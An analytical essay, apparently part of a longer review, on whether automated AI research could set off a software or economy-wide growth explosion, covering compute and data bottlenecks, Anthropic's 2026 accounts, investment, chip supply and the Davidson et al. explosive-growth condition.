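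The data on companies' research compute is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's research compute at a third of its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Denain and Wu, who count only final runs as training, imply that research compute was about nine times training compute for the same company and year. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be distorted. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because assuming a fixed ratio makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year.

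The two versions still gave contrasting results in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, including one that used only data from DeepMind, where the wage data are best. However, a different way of pricing compute lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, too close to the threshold of 1 to tell which side the true value is on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive. That seems right, since the study is more useful for identifying what the answer depends on than for choosing between the two estimates.

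### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

Suppose an experiment has to use at least 1% as much compute as the largest training run to be informative, and a company has as much compute for experiments as for that run. The company can do 100 experiments. If its compute for both grows tenfold, it can still do only 100. But if experiments of the original size remain informative, it can do 1,000. The first version of Whitfill and Wu's model assumes that experiments can stay the same size, and the second assumes that they have to grow with the largest training run.

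One reply to the objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought gives the example of an improvement that lets researchers train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, so that everyone with a laptop can run experiments at that scale. The 700-fold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 shows that this effect is real, but whether it helps depends on the same dispute about whether experiments must be close to the frontier. If they must, a company can't run any more of them than before, because better algorithms also make the largest runs more powerful.

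Researchers could also get better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models with as few as 4 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Earlier work had found that models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable guides to larger ones, but Lourie and colleagues found that the problem was mostly poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no trend. With 256 combinations, a trend fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the performance of a model with 268 million.

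Researchers can try hundreds of settings on small models because each run takes so little compute. A single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used this approach to compare two positions for the transformer's normalization layers, which help keep training stable. They reached the same answer that the field had taken nearly three years to settle on, using about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs.

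But the method predicted reliably only up to about a tenfold increase in model size. Beyond that, small errors in the trend became large ones. In the comparison of normalization layers, extending the trends one way even suggested that the losing design would eventually win at untested sizes. The largest models are far bigger than any in the study, so the study doesn't show that small experiments can replace large ones.

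A single improvement in prediction would also not be enough if σ is close to zero. A company that could learn from runs a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many experiments, but this would be a one-time gain. For a growing AI workforce to keep speeding up research on the same chips, predictions would have to keep improving, or experiments would have to become more useful in some other way.

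AI researchers might get more out of limited computing power by choosing experiments more carefully. Forethought expects them to catch bugs before a run starts, compare each result with everything already known, and stop a run as soon as the important result is clear. *TasteVal* (2026) provides some evidence for this, finding that Claude Opus 5.0 got more out of its experimental compute when it did more thinking. But the extra thinking also uses compute, so it helps only if it saves more than it uses.

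More computing power doesn't help an agent that designs poor experiments. In a test in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI agent repeated eight research projects on much more powerful chips with the same budget. Its papers' average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. This suggests that agents had room to improve without more compute, at least on small projects. The result is weak evidence of how a company would fare once its AI researchers designed experiments well but didn't have enough chips to run them.

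Forethought also suggests moving to research that needs less compute, such as better scaffolds and prompts, or even to AI that people or machines design directly rather than train. No measurements show that either approach could sustain progress on a fixed stock of chips.

The easiest way to learn more may be to ask research managers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling only the researchers would add almost no progress, compute is already the tighter limit. The answers would be opinions, and they would cover only a doubling, whereas an explosion would involve a change of a hundredfold or more. But they would come from people who make decisions about researchers and compute every day.

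### Running out of data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is already better than they are.

Companies have partly avoided this limit by letting models learn from their own successful attempts at problems with checkable answers. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a proof or test a program. Much of AI research also suits the method, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether it got faster. In biology, the model might have to wait for a slow, expensive laboratory experiment whose result is hard to interpret.

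*Grounded Scaling* (2026) argues that extra compute eventually stops helping unless the supply of checkable information from the real world also grows. This is an interpretation of earlier evidence, and it doesn't establish where that limit is. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a study which argues that most algorithmic progress has let models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would ease the shortage.

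A shortage of data might limit what an explosion produces without preventing it, because the software loop needs only the abilities that improve AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its other abilities lag behind for lack of data. Such a system might be very good at training its successors but mediocre at biology.

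Replacing human text with synthetic data also shifts some of the bottleneck from data back to computing power, since generating and checking millions of attempts takes chips. Research on data may also need larger experiments than research on model design. Lourie and colleagues could use small models because two models that predict the same text equally well tend to have the same abilities. This stops being true when researchers change the training data, so they can't use the method to find out which data would make a large model more capable.

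### Waiting for training to finish

Epoch AI found that training runs for leading models have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and estimated that companies would gain nothing by letting them exceed roughly nine months. A competitor that started later, with better chips and methods, would finish with a better model. If the trend up to 2025 continued, runs would reach that limit around 2027. Faster progress would make long runs even less attractive, because a model could be out of date before its training ended.

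If training each new generation of models had to take three months, development cycles would have the kind of minimum length that Ord describes. But companies could shorten the runs by using part of each efficiency gain for speed. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model more powerful.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much retraining would slow an explosion. Its central guess is that software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company also has to halve the training time, which uses up one more doubling. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. Retraining matters more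 if the explosion would otherwise be very fast, because a company that would have needed only one doubling to double the pace would need two.

Forethought also ran a simple simulation in which training runs still take 100 days when AI takes over the research, and software is already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. In a typical case, the simulation reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. If runs have already shortened to 30 days, it takes 10 months. Retraining adds much more than 20% to the time because the simulation starts with training runs that are slow compared with everything else. A sudden switch to automated research would look more like the simulation, while a gradual one would give companies time to shorten their runs first.

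Both calculations suggest that retraining would delay an explosion without blocking it, but they assume that shorter training runs remain possible. Some training steps have to happen in order, and if these set a minimum length for a run, the delay could be much greater. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time would limit progress.

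Companies can also improve a model after its main training run by giving it better tools, better instructions or a short period of further training. A study that Forethought cites found that single improvements of this kind often raised performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute would have, and occasionally as much as using a hundred times. A company could therefore upgrade its AI researchers several times while the next model is still training. Nobody has measured how many such upgrades a model can receive before they stop helping.

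## Can AI revenue and investment pay for ever more research?

A company that runs short of chips for experiments can buy more if it has the money. In the economic feedback loop, that money comes from sales of existing models or from investors hoping for a share of later profits. At Anthropic, sales now cover almost all spending, while investors are funding a much larger expansion that future sales would have to justify. At OpenAI, investors still appear to fund more than half of all spending, based on the latest reported figures.

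### Following the money at Anthropic

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated them to the end of September. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Compute cost the company $8.9 billion. Most of this went on research and development (R&D), and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

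For every $100 of revenue, Anthropic therefore spent less than $19 on compute to serve its customers and more than $36 on other compute, mostly for R&D. All its other expenses, including staff, came to about $49. In total, it spent roughly $104, slightly more than it earned.

The first part of the loop clearly works, because customers pay several times the cost of the compute used to serve them. But not all of the remaining $81 is available for research. Anthropic also sells its models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, it counts all the money from those sales as revenue and then pays the cloud company a share.

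The next table shows how the accounts changed during 2026, in billions of dollars. It combines figures from Rijo; Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*; and *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Some entries for the first two quarters come from subtracting or dividing published totals.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
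|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All operating expenses | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's second-quarter profit was its only one in seven quarters, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it usually pays, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94 billion of that reflects the rising value of financial instruments such as notes that convert into its shares.

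### Customers or investors?

Revenue covered 96% of Anthropic's expenses in the first nine months of 2026, up from less than half in 2025. The table compares this with other AI companies. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 figures for Anthropic, partly from press reports, and those for MiniMax and Z.ai from the Chinese companies' financial documents. OpenAI's figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* for 2025 and from the website TensorFeed, a weaker source, for early 2026.

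| Company and period | Revenue | Expenses | Share that revenue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $9.7 billion | 46% |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, January–March 2026 | $5.7 billion | $12.7 billion | 45% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $53 million | $314 million | 17% |
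| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $27 million | $312 million | 9% |

OpenAI has probably grown a good deal since March. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion that month, which would leave about $35 billion for OpenAI.

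Anthropic's operations still generate little cash compared with the capital it has raised. In the first nine months of 2026, they generated $6.6 billion in net cash, while the company raised $95 billion from private investors. Its public offering in November included 801 million new shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets IPO Price Range at $70 to $78 as Roadshow Begins* (2026). At the final price of $83, those shares would bring in about $66.5 billion, ten times the net cash from those nine months of operations.

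In late October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. Investors are therefore mainly funding the next turn of the feedback loop, which will be far larger. Anthropic has signed contracts to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year.

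The large cloud companies provide some of the capital and receive much of the spending. Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy more than $100 billion of computing from Amazon and at least $121 billion of cloud services from Google, another of its investors. Amazon and Google can pay for data centres out of older businesses such as online shopping and advertising, so their spending reflects what they expect AI to earn more than what it has earned.

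Goldman Sachs estimates that companies will invest about $7.6 trillion in AI computing, data centres and power from 2026 to 2031, R&D World reports. This averages almost $1.3 trillion a year, more than twelve times what Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning in July. The comparison is rough, since other companies also earn money from AI and much of this hardware will never be used for research. Even so, AI revenue is clearly not yet enough to pay for expansion on that scale.

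### When the loop pays for itself

The loop can pay for its own growth only if revenue keeps up with the cost of research. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on R&D and has exactly $10 billion in revenue left after all other costs. It then raises R&D spending tenfold, to $100 billion. Assume that revenue is proportional to R&D spending raised to the power e, and that the company always keeps the same share of revenue for R&D.

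| e | Revenue after a tenfold rise in R&D | Available for R&D each year | Outside money needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | $32 billion | $68 billion |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times as much | $63 billion | $37 billion |
| 1 | 10 times as much | $100 billion | none |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as much | $158 billion | none, with $58 billion to spare |

If e is below 1, each further increase in R&D leaves a larger gap for investors to fill, while above 1 the loop funds its own growth. This threshold resembles the one for r but concerns money, so a company could have an r above 1 and still run short of funds, for example if competition forced it to pass most of the gains on to its customers.

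R&D spending can still grow for years when e is below 1. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on R&D, the resulting sales leave $20 billion for more R&D, and the company reinvests all the available money each year. At e = 0.8, its R&D spending rises from $10 billion to $20 billion, then to $35 billion, $54 billion and $77 billion. The growth rate keeps falling, and spending never passes $320 billion. At e = 1.2, spending rises from $10 billion to $20 billion, then to $46 billion, $125 billion and $413 billion.

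The starting margin also determines whether an extra dollar of R&D earns back more than a dollar. The extra dollar brings in e times the average return. When sales leave $2 for each dollar of R&D and e is 0.8, an extra dollar brings in $1.60. Once the average has fallen to $1, an extra dollar brings in only 80 cents, and investors who fund further growth lose money.

An annual loss doesn't show that AI research has stopped paying for itself, because the spending comes before the sales. If a company spends $1 billion on a model that earns $2 billion the next year, and in that year spends $5 billion on a successor, it reports a $3 billion loss. The successor would be a good investment if it earned $10 billion, and a very bad one if it earned $4 billion. Outside capital lets the company cover the loss before it knows how much the successor will earn.

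Nobody has published a good estimate of e. Anthropic's accounts allow a crude one, but it depends on the period chosen. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times as high as a year earlier, while compute spending was 4.3 times as high. If the extra compute had caused all the extra revenue, e would be about 1.8. But between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by 47% and compute spending by 78%, which would put e at about 0.7.

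The lower figure is partly due to high prices. If the $5 billion of short-term compute had cost about a third less, compute spending would have grown no faster than revenue. Neither figure is a true measure of e, because compute spending includes the cost of serving customers and current sales depend on earlier research. Still, the third-quarter result is a reason not to assume that the previous year's unusually high returns will continue.

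A single company can also grow by taking customers from its competitors, which the industry as a whole cannot do. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, from spring 2026, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing faster once it had caught up. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue would grow about 4.6-fold in a year, much closer to OpenAI's pace.

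### Will customers keep paying more?

Many businesses have yet to earn anything from AI. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than before. Businesses that see no benefit could eventually stop buying AI.

Anthropic's sales have grown anyway because existing customers spend much more. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Fewer than 12,000 customers, who each spent more than $100,000 in the past year, provided 74% of revenue. A small group of companies could therefore support rapid growth for some time while most of the economy sees little profit from AI. The McKinsey figure also counts companies and doesn't measure how much each one gains. But customers can't keep increasing their spending ninefold every year,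 so growth will eventually have to spread to more of the economy.

Most of Anthropic's customers could also leave quickly, while the company is bound by long contracts for computing (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of September, customers had contracts for $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than 2% of what Anthropic had promised to spend. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product.

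Cheap open models put pressure on prices. The Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download its Kimi models, so other companies can adapt them and run them on their own chips. Cursor, which sells coding tools, built one of its models on Kimi instead of relying entirely on Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI has also cut its prices sharply.

So far the damage to Anthropic's revenue looks modest. Lower prices on new models, together with discounts, reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so revenue grew by 47% instead of about 52%. Price cuts can even increase total sales if they lead customers to use much more AI. The greater danger to the loop is that competitors offer something almost as good before a company has earned back the billions it spent on a new model. Society would still benefit from the research, but the company would have less to spend on the next round.

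Anthropic's contracts with chip and cloud suppliers show roughly how much its revenue needs to grow. After the $70 billion due by the end of September 2027, it owes another $378 billion by the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. To keep the third quarter's ratio of revenue to compute spending, it would need average revenue of about $200 billion a year over that period, two and a half times the annual rate of $80 billion that Sacra estimates for October 2026. This is not an extreme target for a company whose revenue grew by 47% in one quarter. But that revenue would cover only the compute Anthropic has already ordered, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more.

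### Will investors keep filling the gap?

Lenders have been willing to lend long before the revenue arrived. In November 2025, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was under $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan for data centres and chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged.

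Most of the debt paid for chips. A separate company borrowed $34.5 billion to buy chips designed by Google and Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the chips can be sold, and Broadcom has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that $30 billion but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't back, partly because that portion is also repaid last. Another $15.2 billion financed five data-centre projects, and Google promised to cover part of the rent if the company leasing them defaults.

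Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Lenders risked $4.5 billion without Broadcom's help, but most of the money depended on guarantees from companies that profit when Anthropic buys more chips. A fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic and its guarantors at the same time. *AI: Anthropic Puts a Price on Its IPO* (Parekh, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which chip suppliers planned to buy another $26 billion of shares alongside the November share sale.

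Investors became more nervous after Epoch AI wrote in August. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, November 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) described worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

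Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. For its IPO, the company set a price range that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some people had suggested weeks earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). It then sold the shares above that range, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*).

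The share falls therefore made capital more expensive without cutting it off, at least for the company with the strongest recent growth. A company that still relies on investors for more than half its spending is more exposed, because it would have to cut research if they lost confidence, even if the research was going well technically. Expectations can also reinforce themselves. Investment pays for better models, which raise expected profits and attract more investment, and the same process can run in reverse when expectations fall.

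### From money to chips

The supply of chips limits how much computing AI companies can buy, however much money they have. Nvidia, the largest AI chip company, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, with about 93% from data centres. Its net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Some of Nvidia's customers are spending investors' money, so its profits don't show that AI has begun to pay for itself. The size of those profits also suggests that prices could fall a long way if chips became less scarce, and the same budget would then buy far more computing.

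The supply of chips is growing more slowly than AI revenue. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster, 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit the work better. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Epoch AI (November 2026) expects that growth to slow.

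If the leading AI companies' budgets grow faster than the supply of chips, they can bid chips away from other users or pay higher prices. They have some room to take chips from other users, since they use only a minority of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. If they have a third of it, and their demand for chips grows 4.6-fold a year while supply grows 2.5-fold, they would need every AI chip in the world in less than two years. Todd reports that the cost of renting AI chips has already risen, by about 30% in four months in early 2026, after falling by about 30% a year.

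Construction time slows the loop further. Anthropic normally books compute 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Deutscher, and had to pay extra in the third quarter because demand was higher than it expected. One leased data centre in Kentucky will deliver its capacity of about 400 megawatts in stages during 2027 and 2028. Data-centre developers also need permits and large power connections, and new power plants and chip factories can take even longer.

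These delays are one reason outside capital matters so much. A company that waited for profits before ordering chips would have to wait first for sales and then for construction. Investors' money lets it order earlier, so that the chips arrive at about the time it hopes to have customers for them. Investors bear the losses if the customers don't come, and their money can't make construction much faster. Higher revenue in 2026 is therefore likely to affect the supply of compute mainly in 2027 and later.

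### Research or the rest of the economy?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think the economic loop will do more than automated research to transform the world. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. They think automating research alone would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth, but that the same technology could create even more value in other work.

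Output per hour of work in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. By one estimate, private and public R&D each contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, together only about a fifth of the total, while about half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. The United States spends about $5 trillion a year on such investment and about $1 trillion on private R&D. It also spends roughly 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, which makes ordinary work a much larger market for AI.

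Companies also have reason to favour ordinary work over research, because much of the benefit from research goes to others. Competitors may copy a better method that a company invents, but the company keeps the savings from automating its own accounts department.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will take over research first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling samples, using equipment and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already be able to do most other jobs. They therefore expect several waves of disruptive automation before any dramatic acceleration in science. A larger economy could then invest more in chips, factories and equipment, and growth might eventually reach ten times today's rate or more.

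For AI research, they think a software explosion is possible but unlikely, because progress also needs data from experiments. If labour could replace compute only as easily as it replaces machinery in manufacturing, the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

Critics have replied that AI research is unusually easy to automate early. It needs no laboratory samples, faces little regulation, and can absorb many failed attempts because one excellent idea can make up for them. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could be worthwhile even while capable AI is still expensive to run. AI companies also understand the work well and have years of their own records to train on. The critics add that automating AI research, chip design and military technology could matter more for national power than its share of economic output suggests, so governments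 may prioritize those areas. They also point out that Erdil and Barnett leave out the chip-design loop, to which Forethought gave better odds than software alone.

The medical example is weak evidence about AI research for the same reason, since most of an AI researcher's work happens on a computer. Past growth figures are also a doubtful guide to research that improves its own workforce, because they come from research that didn't. Erdil and Barnett make the stronger point that AI companies need revenue from customers, very few of whom are AI researchers. If AI were good only at improving AI, investors would have to pay for all of its development until it could do something else that people would buy.

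So far, automating ordinary work and automating AI research have overlapped. Brookhart and colleagues credit much of Anthropic's commercial success in 2026 to Claude Code, which automates programming. Customers buy it for ordinary software work, and their payments help fund AI research, where automated programming is also useful. Anthropic has nevertheless put most of its compute into R&D instead of serving those customers, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to have AI take over more of that research. A company in this position can both sell ordinary automation and automate research, at least while it can afford enough chips for both.

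## What happens when the technical and economic loops are combined?

A software loop that would fade on a fixed set of chips might keep going if better chips and more money kept arriving. Davidson and colleagues combined these effects in one model of the economy and derived a condition for explosive growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. With their central estimates, AI meets the condition once it does about 13% of the work people now do, if it takes over the same share of ordinary jobs and of research. The threshold is low partly because chip research has had unusually mild diminishing returns, and partly because the basic model doesn't let the remaining human work become a bottleneck.

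### Two fading loops can add up to an explosion

Suppose AI does all the research on software and on chips, and r is 0.6 in both fields. Either loop alone would fade, because 1% more research would eventually bring only 0.6% more progress. But AI labour depends on both technologies. If software becomes 1% more efficient, the same chips can run 1% more AI researchers, and the same budget can also run 1% more if chips deliver 1% more computing per dollar. A 1% rise in AI labour therefore brings 0.6% better software and 0.6% better chips, which together supply about 1.2% more AI labour. Progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find in both fields as quickly as before.

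Forethought used similar reasoning to estimate rough odds for the separate loops, and concluded that acceleration was even more likely with all of them running together. Its note isn't independent support for the 2026 paper, because it drew on then-unpublished mathematics by two of the paper's four authors, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden.

### Output can build machines but not people

The economic loop exists even without AI, but each round is weaker than the last. Suppose output rises by 1%, and the economy invests enough of the increase to have 1% more machines and buildings. If 40% of all income goes to the owners of machines and buildings, this investment raises output by about another 0.4%. That pays for a further round of investment, which adds 0.16%, and so on, for a total increase of about 1.67%. The rounds shrink because investment adds machines and buildings but doesn't add people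 to work with them.

AI workers are different because money can buy more of them. Higher output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers, who raise output again. If AI could do every task in production, doubling the machines and the AI workers would double output, and the loop would no longer fade. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a short summary of their paper, that growth explodes if each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar in output.

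### The combined condition

The full condition for explosive growth is

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of human tasks that AI has taken over in one part of the economy. The subscript Y stands for producing ordinary goods and services, S for research on AI software, H for research on computing hardware, and A for research on all other technology. Each β measures how quickly ideas in that field get harder to find, so 1/β is the field's r if researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Capital, such as machines and buildings, receives a share α of income, and labour receives the remaining 1 − α. The last term includes 1 − α because better general technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which raise output further. With a labour share of 0.6, this feedback multiplies the original gain by 1.67, as in the example above.

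The sum is the percentage by which AI labour eventually grows in response to a 1% rise in AI labour. If AI does all software research and nothing else, only the f_S/β_S term remains, and the condition becomes the familiar r > 1.

The central values come mainly from Bloom and colleagues' long-run data on chips and the whole economy, and from a study of language models. The last column shows how much fully automating each activity would add to the sum.

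| Activity | β | Contribution if fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary production | none | 1 |
| AI software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| All other research | 3.1 | 0.54 |

If AI automates the same share f of every activity, the sum is 7.54 × f, which passes 1 when f is about 13%. Hardware research supplies two thirds of that total. By this formula, automating 1% of chip research does as much as automating 5% of ordinary production or 9% of general research. (The authors' summary gives a ratio of about ten for chip research against ordinary production, which these values don't reproduce.)

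Ordinary production is the only activity whose contribution doesn't depend on an estimate of β. This helps explain what Trammell and Korinek found when they reviewed many models of economies with highly capable AI. Fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough to cause it. Whether automating research is enough depends on how fast the returns to research diminish.

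### How much rests on the chip estimate

A β_H of 0.2 corresponds to the historical r of 5 for chips. That r is probably too high when only labour grows, so the next table shows the results if β_H is 0.4 instead.

| What AI automates | Share needed if β_H = 0.2 | Share needed if β_H = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every activity equally | 13% | 20% |
| Software and hardware research only | 17% | 29% |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 40% |
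| Software research only | 100% | 100% |

The software estimate hardly affects the first row. If β_S were 3 instead of 1, the threshold for equal automation would rise only from 13% to 15%. If the sum left out both kinds of AI research, the threshold would rise to 65%. The low threshold therefore comes from assuming that chips will keep improving about as readily as they did during half a century of Moore's law, and that AI can take over part of that work. Chips may improve less readily as transistors approach physical limits.

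### What it means to automate 13%

The model divides work into tasks, and a task counts as automated only if AI does it instead of people. A programmer who uses AI for every task but still directs and checks all of the work might have automated very little. A survey finding that 13% of employees use AI at work therefore doesn't measure progress towards the threshold. The model also weights tasks by their economic importance, which here is the same as their share of spending. If AI did tasks that account for 13% of what a sector spends on human and AI labour, the sector's automated share would be 13%.

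Equal automation also has to include much physical work, such as construction, nursing and running a chip factory. AI could do half of all programming and still have automated far less than 13% of some of these. This gap matters less if research is automated first, because hardware research has a large weight.

The basic model assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1, so AI can make up for scarce human labour without limit, even if it does only a few tasks. With 13% of tasks automated, a millionfold increase in AI labour would raise the combined output of labour about sixfold. If the elasticity were 0.5, the total gain from automating those tasks could never exceed about 32%, even if people moved freely to the remaining work. The 13% threshold therefore depends on the assumption that human work never becomes a hard limit.

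### Why the threshold gives no date

Growth responds more and more strongly as the automated share approaches the 13% threshold, rather than jumping when it gets there. If the sum is 0.5, a 1% rise in AI labour leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If the sum is 0.9, the total is 10%. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

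Just above the threshold, acceleration can be very slow. In the earlier example of the software loop, where the first doubling takes a year, an r of 1.5 leads to infinity in just under five years, an r of 1.1 in 16 years, and an r of 1.01 in 146 years. An economy-wide explosion could be slower still, because ordinary output now takes decades to double. Davidson and colleagues agree that an economy close to the threshold might take many decades to explode.

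In the most dramatic simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The model reaches a singularity, the point at which its equations give infinite output, within six years. Full automation of software research adds 1 to the sum, which is exactly the threshold. The other sectors add 0.33, of which hardware research supplies 0.25. The singularity arrives quickly because the sum is well above 1 and because the simulation starts from recent trends in AI progress, which is much faster than economic growth.

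The six-year figure is based on AI already doing all the software research, so it is not a forecast counted from today. The simulation also ignores bottlenecks, and its authors call it an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. Its result depends much more on the software estimate than the 13% threshold does. If β_S were 1.5, software research would contribute only 0.67, the sum would fall just below 1, and there would be no explosion. Doubling β_H to 0.4 would leave the sum above 1, at 1.2.

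A shortage of chips for experiments could reduce software's contribution in the same way. The earlier correction, which cut r to a third, doesn't apply directly here, because it assumed fixed compute, whereas in this model the economy can buy more. But the six-year result would be doubtful if chip production couldn't keep up.

### Automation against the remaining human tasks

Davidson and colleagues also consider the case where tasks are complements. As AI labour becomes abundant, each addition to it then matters less, an effect they call "endogenous dampening". Automating new tasks counteracts this, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

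Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, AI does 20% of tasks, and the number of people stays constant. At first, 1% more AI labour raises the combined output of labour by 0.2%. Once AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% adds only about 0.02%, because the tasks people do limit output. The next table shows what share of tasks AI would have to do by then to bring the effect back to 0.2%.

| Growth in AI labour | Share of tasks AI must do |
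|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Tenfold | 44% |
| A hundredfold | 71% |
| A thousandfold | 89% |

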